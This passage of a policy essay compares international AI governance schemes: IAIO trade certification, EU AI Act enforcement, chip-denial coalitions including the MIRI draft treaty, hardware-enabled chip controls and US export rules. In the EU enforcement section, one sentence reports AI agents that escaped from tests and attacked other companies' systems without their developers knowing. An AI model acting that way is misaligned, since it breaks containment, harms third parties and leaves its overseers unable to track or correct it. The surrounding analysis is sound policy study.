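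Syria stayed out of the convention for 16 years despite these limits. It had begun its weapons programme long before the convention existed, and some useful ingredients were on none of the three lists. In the 2000s, Germany licensed the export to Syria, for stated civilian uses, of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that could help make the nerve agent sarin. The German government said it had no evidence that Syria had misused them.

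Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped negotiate an alternative. Syria submitted its accession on 14 September, and the UN Security Council then ordered it to cooperate with the destruction of its weapons.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for weapons. Foreign ships removed the declared stockpile by June 2014, during the country's civil war. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous material at sea, and commercial plants abroad destroyed the rest by January 2016. Syria's declared production sites were also destroyed.

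South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Syria had used chemical weapons only weeks before it joined the convention, so the same kind of selection effect does not explain its disarmament. Membership alone does not explain it, because Syria joined under the threat of force. The convention supplied inspectors, a procedure for destroying the weapons and a legal duty that outlasted the threat.

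The attacks continued. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and sarin in April 2017 at Khan Shaykhun, where more than 80 people died. In 2023 the OPCW's investigators also blamed Syrian government forces for a 2018 chlorine attack in Douma that killed 43. Syria denied using chemical weapons. States do not have to declare ordinary stocks of chlorine because it has so many civilian uses, but using it as a weapon is illegal.

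The sarin was stronger evidence that Syria had not fully disarmed. Investigators found that its chemical markers matched samples of an ingredient that the OPCW had taken from Syria's original stockpile during the destruction work. Without those samples, the source would have been harder to identify. The OPCW also found gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declarations, and the government's repeated amendments did not resolve them.

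Russia's political protection of Syria limited the response. In 2017, Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation, but OPCW members voted the next year to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2021, they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might still need checking.

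Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention removed a large stockpile from Syria and gave investigators evidence they would otherwise have lacked, but Syria could still carry out further attacks. A state joining an AI agreement could similarly surrender its known chips and models but keep an undeclared copy or data centre. Other states would still be safer than before, as long as they did not assume the declaration was complete and relax their own precautions.

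## Making access to AI markets depend on certification

Trade treaties have a better record than most other treaties, and in 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed using trade to enforce rules on frontier AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for states and certify those that met them. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states chips and models.

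Trager and colleagues cite the treaty review by Hoffman and his team in support of their plan, but the review only partly applies. A safety agreement that uses trade as a penalty is closer to the security and environmental treaties in the review than to the more successful trade treaties.

### What a state would do to join

Because the IAIO would certify states and not companies, its assessors would check whether a state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the law could require three kinds of licence:

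- **Models** trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would describe the data, training method and hardware to the regulator in advance.
- **Companies** that train models above a compute threshold. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules before.
- **Data centres** above a set size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would account for the chips they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models.

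Both numbers are examples, and 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of the threshold that was common in 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The examples also leave a gap. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, like those described earlier, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. An unlicensed data centre just under the size limit could therefore take about a month to train a model that needs a licence, and its operator would have no duty to check the customer.

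A small state might have one data centre of 3,000 chips, no frontier developer and no technical regulator. Its parliament would pass the licensing law and set penalties. The government could then ask the IAIO to monitor the data centre on its behalf. IAIO staff would do the technical checks, but only the state could impose a fine or close the site. The IAIO would certify the state if the law met the standard and the government seemed likely to act on what the monitors found.

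Certification would open members' markets to the state's AI products, but it would not guarantee access to chips, because exporting governments could still refuse to supply them for other reasons. The monitoring service would spare the state the cost of building its own technical agency, and its results might be more believable than the state's own checks. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, once compared inspection to lift maintenance, where a notice that the building's owner had checked the lift might not reassure anyone.

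### What happens when a large market leaves

Enforcement usually requires one state to punish another, and each state may prefer to leave that burden to others. Under a stronger version of the plan, a state would have to write the trade bans into its own law to be certified. A member that kept trading with an outsider would then risk losing its certificate.

Making market access depend on certification makes the agreement harder to ignore but more fragile. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States accounts for 40 per cent of the world's AI market, China for 20, the EU for 20 and everyone else for 20. If all but China are certified, members can trade within 80 per cent of the market and outsiders within 20. If the United States then leaves, members keep 40 per cent and outsiders have 60. A small state would then do better outside, and each further departure would strengthen the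 incentive to leave.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few key markets could start such a cascade. The agreement might then collapse, or shrink to its weaker version, in which states choose whether to impose the bans. That version could survive an American departure if members exempted American products, but the bans would then not apply to many of the leading developers.

No state has set up an IAIO, and the Trump administration's opposition to global AI regulation makes American membership unlikely for now. Meanwhile, a rival group has formed, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to the commentary *China Plants The Flag*, 29 states signed its founding agreement in July 2026. No major Western democracy joined. If its members traded AI freely among themselves, exclusion from a Western-led market would hurt them less.

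### Can customs tell which AI went into a product?

Customs officers can count imported chips, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used AI to design a car part. The ozone treaty's parties had the same difficulty with components cleaned with CFCs. AI services are easier to check, because a regulator can ask the company selling a chatbot whose model it uses. Even then, the company may have altered an open-weight model and renamed it.

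Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They describe technical standards for marking digital files and chain-of-custody schemes, such as the one for certified timber, in which each company records where its material came from. But an importer whose suppliers never mentioned using uncertified AI could honestly declare a product free of it. A workable ban would probably have to cover AI services and products sold mainly for their AI, and exclude products that only used AI in their design.

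The EU has begun to enforce a simpler market ban, which since 2 December 2026 has barred AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. On the first day, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. App stores can help enforce this ban because it depends on what an app does, which anyone can test, whereas an IAIO ban would depend on where the model behind the app came from.

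### Whether the bans would survive trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how far members can discriminate between one another's products. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that trade bans on AI could be legal, assuming that WTO law covers AI at all. States may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, unless the restriction is arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They may also act to protect their essential security interests. WTO law favours technical rules based on international standards, and the IAIO could provide those standards.

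A ban might have to pass a necessity test. WTO judges would weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how severely it restricts trade. They would also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the controls would probably pass if they were effective at reducing risk.

That condition is hard to meet if customs officers cannot identify the AI in a product. An exporter could also argue that testing the product would be less restrictive than banning it. A translation app from an uncertified state may be harmless, even if a laboratory elsewhere in that state is not. Trager and colleagues reply that the exceptions arguably cover how a product is made as well as the product itself.

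The security exception has limits too. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could review whether the conditions for using the exception were met. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning later that year, so a state that lost such a case might face little immediate pressure to lift its ban.

### Whether inspection would leak secrets

Leaving inspection to each country's own regulator would help protect laboratories' secrets, but setting the standards could still expose some. If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO should lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but explaining the change would reveal to rivals that such a method exists.

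To protect sensitive information, a government could recommend a threshold without explaining its technical basis, but other states would then have less reason to accept it. The IAIO could also restrict such information to a few staff, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did with intelligence from governments after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Even with these measures, Trager and colleagues expect leading states to withhold some information.

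Chatham House, a British think tank, judged in 2026 that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Domestic inspection avoids giving outsiders that access, but the IAIO would then have to judge China's regulator largely on evidence that China chose to provide.

### Heavier penalties can keep honest states out

A heavy penalty discourages cheating, but it also makes joining riskier for an honest state, which could be penalized by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that membership is worth V = 10 to a state and following the rules costs C = 4. A state that secretly breaks the rules avoids this cost and gains another G = 5. It faces a penalty F with probability p = 0.5, while an honest member faces the same penalty by mistake with probability e = 0.1.

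An honest member gains V − C − eF, a cheating member gains V + G − pF, and a state outside gains nothing. An honest state therefore joins only if F is below (V − C) ÷ e. A member gains more by being honest than by cheating only if F is above (C + G) ÷ (p − e).

| Chance of catching a cheat (p) | Chance of a mistaken penalty (e) | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 22.5 | 60 |
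| 0.2 | 0.10 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 60 | 120 |

In the second row, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to stop cheating also keeps honest states out. In the third row, the IAIO catches no more cheats but makes fewer mistaken findings, so a penalty can stop cheating without keeping honest states out.

The IAIO's main penalty would be the loss of certification. If losing certification meant losing only the value of membership, F would be 10, which is too small to deter cheating in any row. With the first row's probabilities, membership would have to be worth more than 22.5 for the threat of losing it to be enough. The threat would be stronger against a state whose companies had come to depend on members' customers and chips.

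### The EU AI Act as a partial working version

The EU AI Act also makes market access depend on safety rules, but it puts the duties on companies rather than certifying their home states. A developer from a country with no AI law can sell in Europe if it follows the Act. The rules apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the model is free, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, expects providers to have appointed a representative. His firm represents such providers.

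All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documents and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, though the Act exempts some models released under open licences from these documentation duties. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its provider from the documentation duties or from these additional ones.

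A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI, though the Commission warns that some signatories may be missing. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

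Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, Euronews (2025) reported. No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list either. The leading Chinese model makers also stayed out of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta did sign, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Companies can comply with the law without signing, so this does not prove that they break it.

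### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety. Other questions concerned copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The EU can therefore use the Act at least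 to demand information from Chinese developers that have not signed the Code.

In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the two companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report does not help in those cases, because the company does not have the information.

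By early December the Commission had asked questions under these rules but had announced no formal investigation or fine. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. They warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

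### Whether the rules changed developers' behaviour

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. This is weak evidence of change, because a company can describe existing work in the Code's terms. Better evidence would be a test or security measure that a developer introduced for Europe and then used everywhere.

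In an earlier case, Meta said in 2024 that it would keep new models that handle both images and text out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then barred companies and individuals based there from using the image-reading versions. That dispute was mainly about privacy law and training data rather than the AI Act's safety duties. Anthropic's Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide in June 2026, but Huxiu attributes this to American export controls.

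Whether EU rules will spread further is disputed. Supporters of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of others to adopt EU rules, point to the EU's data protection law of 2016. Trager and colleagues credit the law with influencing company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. AI developers have a reason to follow one set of rules, because they usually sell the same model in many countries and a safety test done for Europe also covers the copies used elsewhere. But rules on how a service behaves are easier to confine to Europe, because a company can switch off a feature for European users.

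Chatham House finds that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the Act have instead avoided strict regulation or sought closer ties with the United States or China. Chatham House also calls the Code contested and vulnerable to political pressure. The American government has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

So far, the evidence that companies adapt is stronger than the evidence that governments copy the law, but neither is strong. The EU is not relying on other governments to copy it. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Donald Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

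### What market access cannot reach

Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, and the AI Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes. A state could therefore earn certification for its commercial laboratories while its army built a more dangerous system. If certification also gave the state access to chips, some could end up in the military project.

Import bans also have little effect on a developer that sells only at home. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about failures during testing because both have European business to protect. A laboratory with no customers in Europe could ignore the questions, and any fine would be hard to collect. This limitation matters most for states with large home markets, where a developer can earn enough to train frontier models without selling abroad.

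The law covers open-weight models but largely cannot control them in practice. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, people in Italy could still download the company's models from elsewhere. European businesses have strong reasons to use such models. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent by switching to DeepSeek, and that the German manufacturer Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into software for managing products from design onwards. If China were uncertified, a strict supply-chain ban could therefore exclude products made with Siemens software, even if all their other inputs came from certified states.

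## How draft AI treaties would treat states that refuse to join

An import ban has little effect on a developer that sells only at home, but that developer still needs chips. Under three proposals, a group of states would supply AI chips to states that accept safety rules and deny them to states that refuse. The proposals differ in who would lead the group, what states would get for joining, and how far members would go to stop a state that refuses. No government has adopted any of them.

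### Two plans that rely on withholding technology

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier developers at home, share the benefits of safe AI and coordinate to keep non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. Poorer members could choose from cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Non-members would face export controls on chips, and perhaps on large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. The group could also expel members that broke the rules, cutting them off from frontier hardware and software.

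O'Keefe warned that a state might collect these benefits and then leave. Any chips or weights it kept would raise c, the chance in the earlier risk test that it reaches a dangerous capability, and the safety rules would no longer apply to it. Reserved capacity that a host country can withdraw is safer.

Under the plan mentioned earlier, which Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified regulation could import large quantities of advanced chips. An International AI Agency would certify each state's regulation, and a state that failed could qualify later by changing its rules. Belfield expects the threat of exclusion to work quickly, because frontier companies must keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive. The ban would also be narrow, because the restricted chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips,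 according to an estimate he cites.

Belfield's plan needs the active support of only a few chip-producing places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He argues that they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with lax rules. But he accepts that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the conditions on chip sales, and that denying states chips encourages smuggling, domestic chipmaking and training methods that need less compute.

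### What members of the MIRI coalition would accept

The third plan goes much further. It is a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence built with present methods could wipe out humanity, so a single outside developer could cause that disaster even if every member held back. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

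The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its rules would depend on the size of a training run:

- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers could train freely.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, they would submit their code and data in advance and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training would be illegal, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

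The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Trager and colleagues used 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of where licensing might begin, but this draft would ban training beyond it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not make large changes to them.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen of these data-centre chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

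In return, a member could buy AI chips and run existing models on them under supervision. The coalition would normally approve chip sales between members, but both leading powers would have to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment, in case a state joined, built factories and then left. The two powers would fund the coalition's regular budget. In a post about states that stay out, MIRI adds two more benefits, access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work and technical help for poorer countries.

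A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, when it kept its reactor and plutonium. The rule could also discourage states from joining, because a government that already owns chips would risk losing them if it joined and later changed its mind, but would have no such obligation if it never joined.

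### What refusers would face

Members would need the coalition's permission to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a state that refused to join, and the coalition would normally deny it. They would also need permission to sell such a state any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in modern smartphones, so the possible trade penalty is far broader than Belfield's. The state could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for banned training, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off this access too.

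MIRI proposes import bans on AI services from states that refuse to join, and limits on the materials those states need to make chips. Researchers who moved to such a state to do banned work could face arrest. These measures respond to ways a state can weaken the coalition without building superintelligence itself. It could hire members' researchers, host members' secret projects, or let its companies undercut firms that pay for safety. Members would also have to spend money monitoring it.

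If sanctions failed and there was credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, the draft would let a member sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the site. The member would have to explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat was over. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The member would not need the council's approval beforehand, but the council would review the action.

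Those promises would not take away a non-party state's rights under international law. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it allows a state to strike first. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a state that never joined the treaty would not break any promise by training one.

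| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The US and democratic allies | The US and allies that make chips | The US and China |
| Main duty of members | Regulate frontier AI | Regulate frontier AI and track chips | Stop large training runs |
| What joiners get | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | Advanced chips | Supervised chips, security and technical help |
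| What refusers face | No chips, and perhaps no cloud access or high-risk models | No large supplies of advanced chips | No AI chips, then sanctions, sabotage or force |

### How soon others would catch up

In the shorter version of their paper, presented at a conference in 2026, Scher and colleagues estimate how soon other developers would catch up after a partial halt. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are rough, and the paper gives no calculation for them.

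If these estimates are about right, China's membership would add roughly 18 months. After that, the coalition's success would depend on states that matter little at the start. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last for decades, which would require containing those remaining states. An agreement between two states might be enough for a government that wanted only a year to improve its safety tests.

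The delay could also be longer or shorter than estimated. A halt would slow developers who now learn from the leaders' published work, because they would have less to copy. But even a few leading researchers could speed up work in a state outside the coalition by moving there.

States outside an agreement would also need chips to catch up, and some would already have them when it began. MIRI expects these stocks to lose value as chips fail and become obsolete. Until then, members would have to find the chips without the host government's help. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so a state that refused to join might finish a training run forbidden to members before anyone noticed the site.

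### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

The 16-chip limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worth trying. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If developers achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about seven days and two years, because they assume 50 per cent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

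These times assume that training methods stand still. In practice, researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the 16 chips can match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in

1,829 days ÷ rᵗ

If the original margin of five years (1,829 days) shrinks by a factor of three each year, it will be about 68 days after three years (1,829 ÷ 27). To keep it at five years, the coalition would have to cut its limit from 16 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be neither possible nor morally acceptable.

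The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which had a margin of error from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Later estimates vary. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about fourfold. Later that year, Ho and another group of colleagues compared models across many benchmarks and found somewhat faster progress than earlier studies had. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that progress had been far slower for small models. They could trace less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year, to improvements that work equally well at any scale. Much of the remaining gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with compute.

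| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5 years | 542 days | 241 days |
| 3-fold | 5 years | 68 days | 7.5 days |
| 4-fold | 5 years | 29 days | 2 days |

If Gundlach and his colleagues are right, a limit on small clusters would last longer than the threefold figure suggests. That would be less reassuring about a state that refuses to join and has a large data centre, because algorithmic gains are bigger at that scale. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho's 2024 study, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

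More efficient algorithms could let a state outside the coalition train a powerful model with fewer chips. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would occupy 1,000 H100s for about eight years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 108 days. Scher and colleagues would counter this with the treaty's ban on research. The head of the coalition's technical body could also tighten the training and chip limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Neither measure would bind scientists in a state that refused to join. MIRI accepts that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take a state with little compute many years.

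### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Ordinary chips keep working after their owner breaks a promise, so a supplier has to trust the buyer's government or keep inspectors on site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into the hardware. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a sealed case and monitor everything going in and out. It could block runs that broke the rules, and certify that a model used less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing how the developer trained it.

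Several states could control those rules together. The second processor would accept new rules only if the agreed states had signed them. It would also stop the AI chip unless the owner installed regular updates, for example every three months. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also destroy tiny fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

This could make it safer to admit a state that others do not fully trust. In the risk test, compliance would depend less on the government's good faith, and the extra chips would add less to c. Renewing permission every three months would still leave a gap if the hardware controlled only whether chips ran, not what they did. At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, 16 times the MIRI limit. To keep a defector below that limit, the states in control would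 have to renew permission about every six days or program the chips to refuse any run above it.

Simpler limits on chips could be ready sooner. Belfield describes chips that are hard to combine for frontier training because the connections between them are slow. Exporters could sell these to states they would not trust with normal chips. A chip's reply to a coded signal could also help confirm its location, since replies from farther away take longer to arrive.

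The full design is not ready. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that strong physical security and reliable checks could take several years to develop. Some data-centre chips already encrypt their work and can confirm how they are configured, but at that time these features did not cover jobs spread across several AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to build controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. They knew of no significant progress in the year or more after the estimate appeared. Producing new chips or modifying old ones would then take more time, so the MIRI draft relies on inspectors in the meantime.

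Even finished devices would have limits, because a chip cannot detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it, as Petrie and colleagues point out. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the controls out. The system would therefore work best on states that depend on imported chips, and those states are also the easiest to contain by refusing to sell them chips.

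### Whether force would make secret projects more likely

A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, split them up or place them near civilians. An attack can also push a government into secrecy. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Iraq to begin the secret weapons programme that inspectors found after the 1991 war.

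Scher and colleagues argue that states would act against a project they considered a threat to their survival, whatever a treaty's terms. They say written rules make the threat of force clearer and reduce its misuse, while inspections and a dispute procedure with short deadlines give states alternatives to force. They cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

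Their reply is stronger for large, visible projects than for small, hidden ones. Members might agree about a data centre with 100,000 chips, but evidence about a suspected cluster of 1,000 could be thin, and the draft would let one member act on its own interpretation of that evidence. Threats are also less believable against a refuser with nuclear weapons, since an attack could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent. For such a state, the coalition would have to rely mostly on inducements and chip controls.

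### Whether other states would accept a council of two

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty if both agreed. Other members could suggest changes but not vote on them. A company in France or India would need American and Chinese approval for a medium-sized training run. Belfield expects his own plan to be criticized, as the nuclear treaty is, for dividing states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. The ozone fund, by contrast, gave donors and recipients an equal number of seats.

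Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects who holds power over AI and can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They would let it grow to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. They also argue that an alliance of the two countries could attract nearly everyone else, because few states could manage without access to either. This is plausible for states that import their chips and depend on trade with either country. It is less clear that those states would enforce the rules with conviction, and a government that joined under pressure might tolerate the hidden clusters that inspectors find hardest to detect.

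### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They think leaders who understood the danger would act, and MIRI's *Summary* adds that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. The draft therefore includes a gradual path. The two countries would first make joint declarations and share limited information, then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and invite other states to join. Their planned AI incident channel resembles one of these early steps.

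A simple model by Petrie and colleagues suggests why beliefs about the danger matter so much. In it, an agreement is likely to hold if racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state that broke the agreement would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. As a rough calculation, if the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, racing at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping the agreement.

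A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and its chance of winning at 75 per cent, and thought victory three times as good as the agreement, would value racing about 2.2 times as much as joining. Unless the government changed its mind about the danger, the coalition would have to cut the government's chance of winning to about a third, for example by denying it chips, to make joining the better choice.

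## US chip exports in exchange for security conditions

The United States already places conditions on AI chip sales, without a treaty and largely on its own authority. It began blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, and has since used export licences to bargain with countries whose companies might pass chips on. Washington writes the terms and can change them at any time, so a state that accepts them is not joining a regime in the usual sense. The terms mostly concern who may use the chips, whereas the draft treaties covered what developers build with them.

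### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs the H100, the chip used in the earlier estimates, in California, but has no chip factories of its own. Its engineers use specialised design software, mainly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and a US-based arm of Germany's Siemens.

Nvidia sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data). TSMC prints the finest layers of the circuit onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs well over $150 million and uses mirrors from the German company Zeiss to direct the light. The factory also needs etching and coating equipment, mostly from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms supply most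 of the light-sensitive chemicals.

A processor that trains large models also needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. TSMC then mounts the processor and several stacks of memory on a shared slice of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. It does most of this packaging in Taiwan too. In 2025 it began producing silicon for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Arizona. Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan, and Dell and Supermicro of the United States, build the chips into servers. The biggest buyers are the American companies Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

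A country that loses access to any of these steps would need years to replace it. Some steps have only one supplier, so a single government can block a rival's progress. The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. But making chip sales conditional works only if every government that hosts an essential supplier cooperates. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands did not introduce matching rules until 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, as Chinese factories bought older types of machine while they still could.

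The United States shares its leverage over chips with partner governments, and it could also lose part of that leverage if they withdrew their cooperation. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a worst case in which the United States sharply limits chip sales even to close allies. Japan and the Netherlands would then drop their existing restrictions on China, and Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly. Other countries would also want Chinese chipmaking to succeed if it became their only reliable source of AI chips. Washington might respond by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology, but Carnegie Endowment warns that using this power broadly would be risky too.

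### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published general rules for selling chips abroad. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put new limits on advanced chips and, for the first time, on the unpublished weights of some powerful models. It divided countries into three groups.

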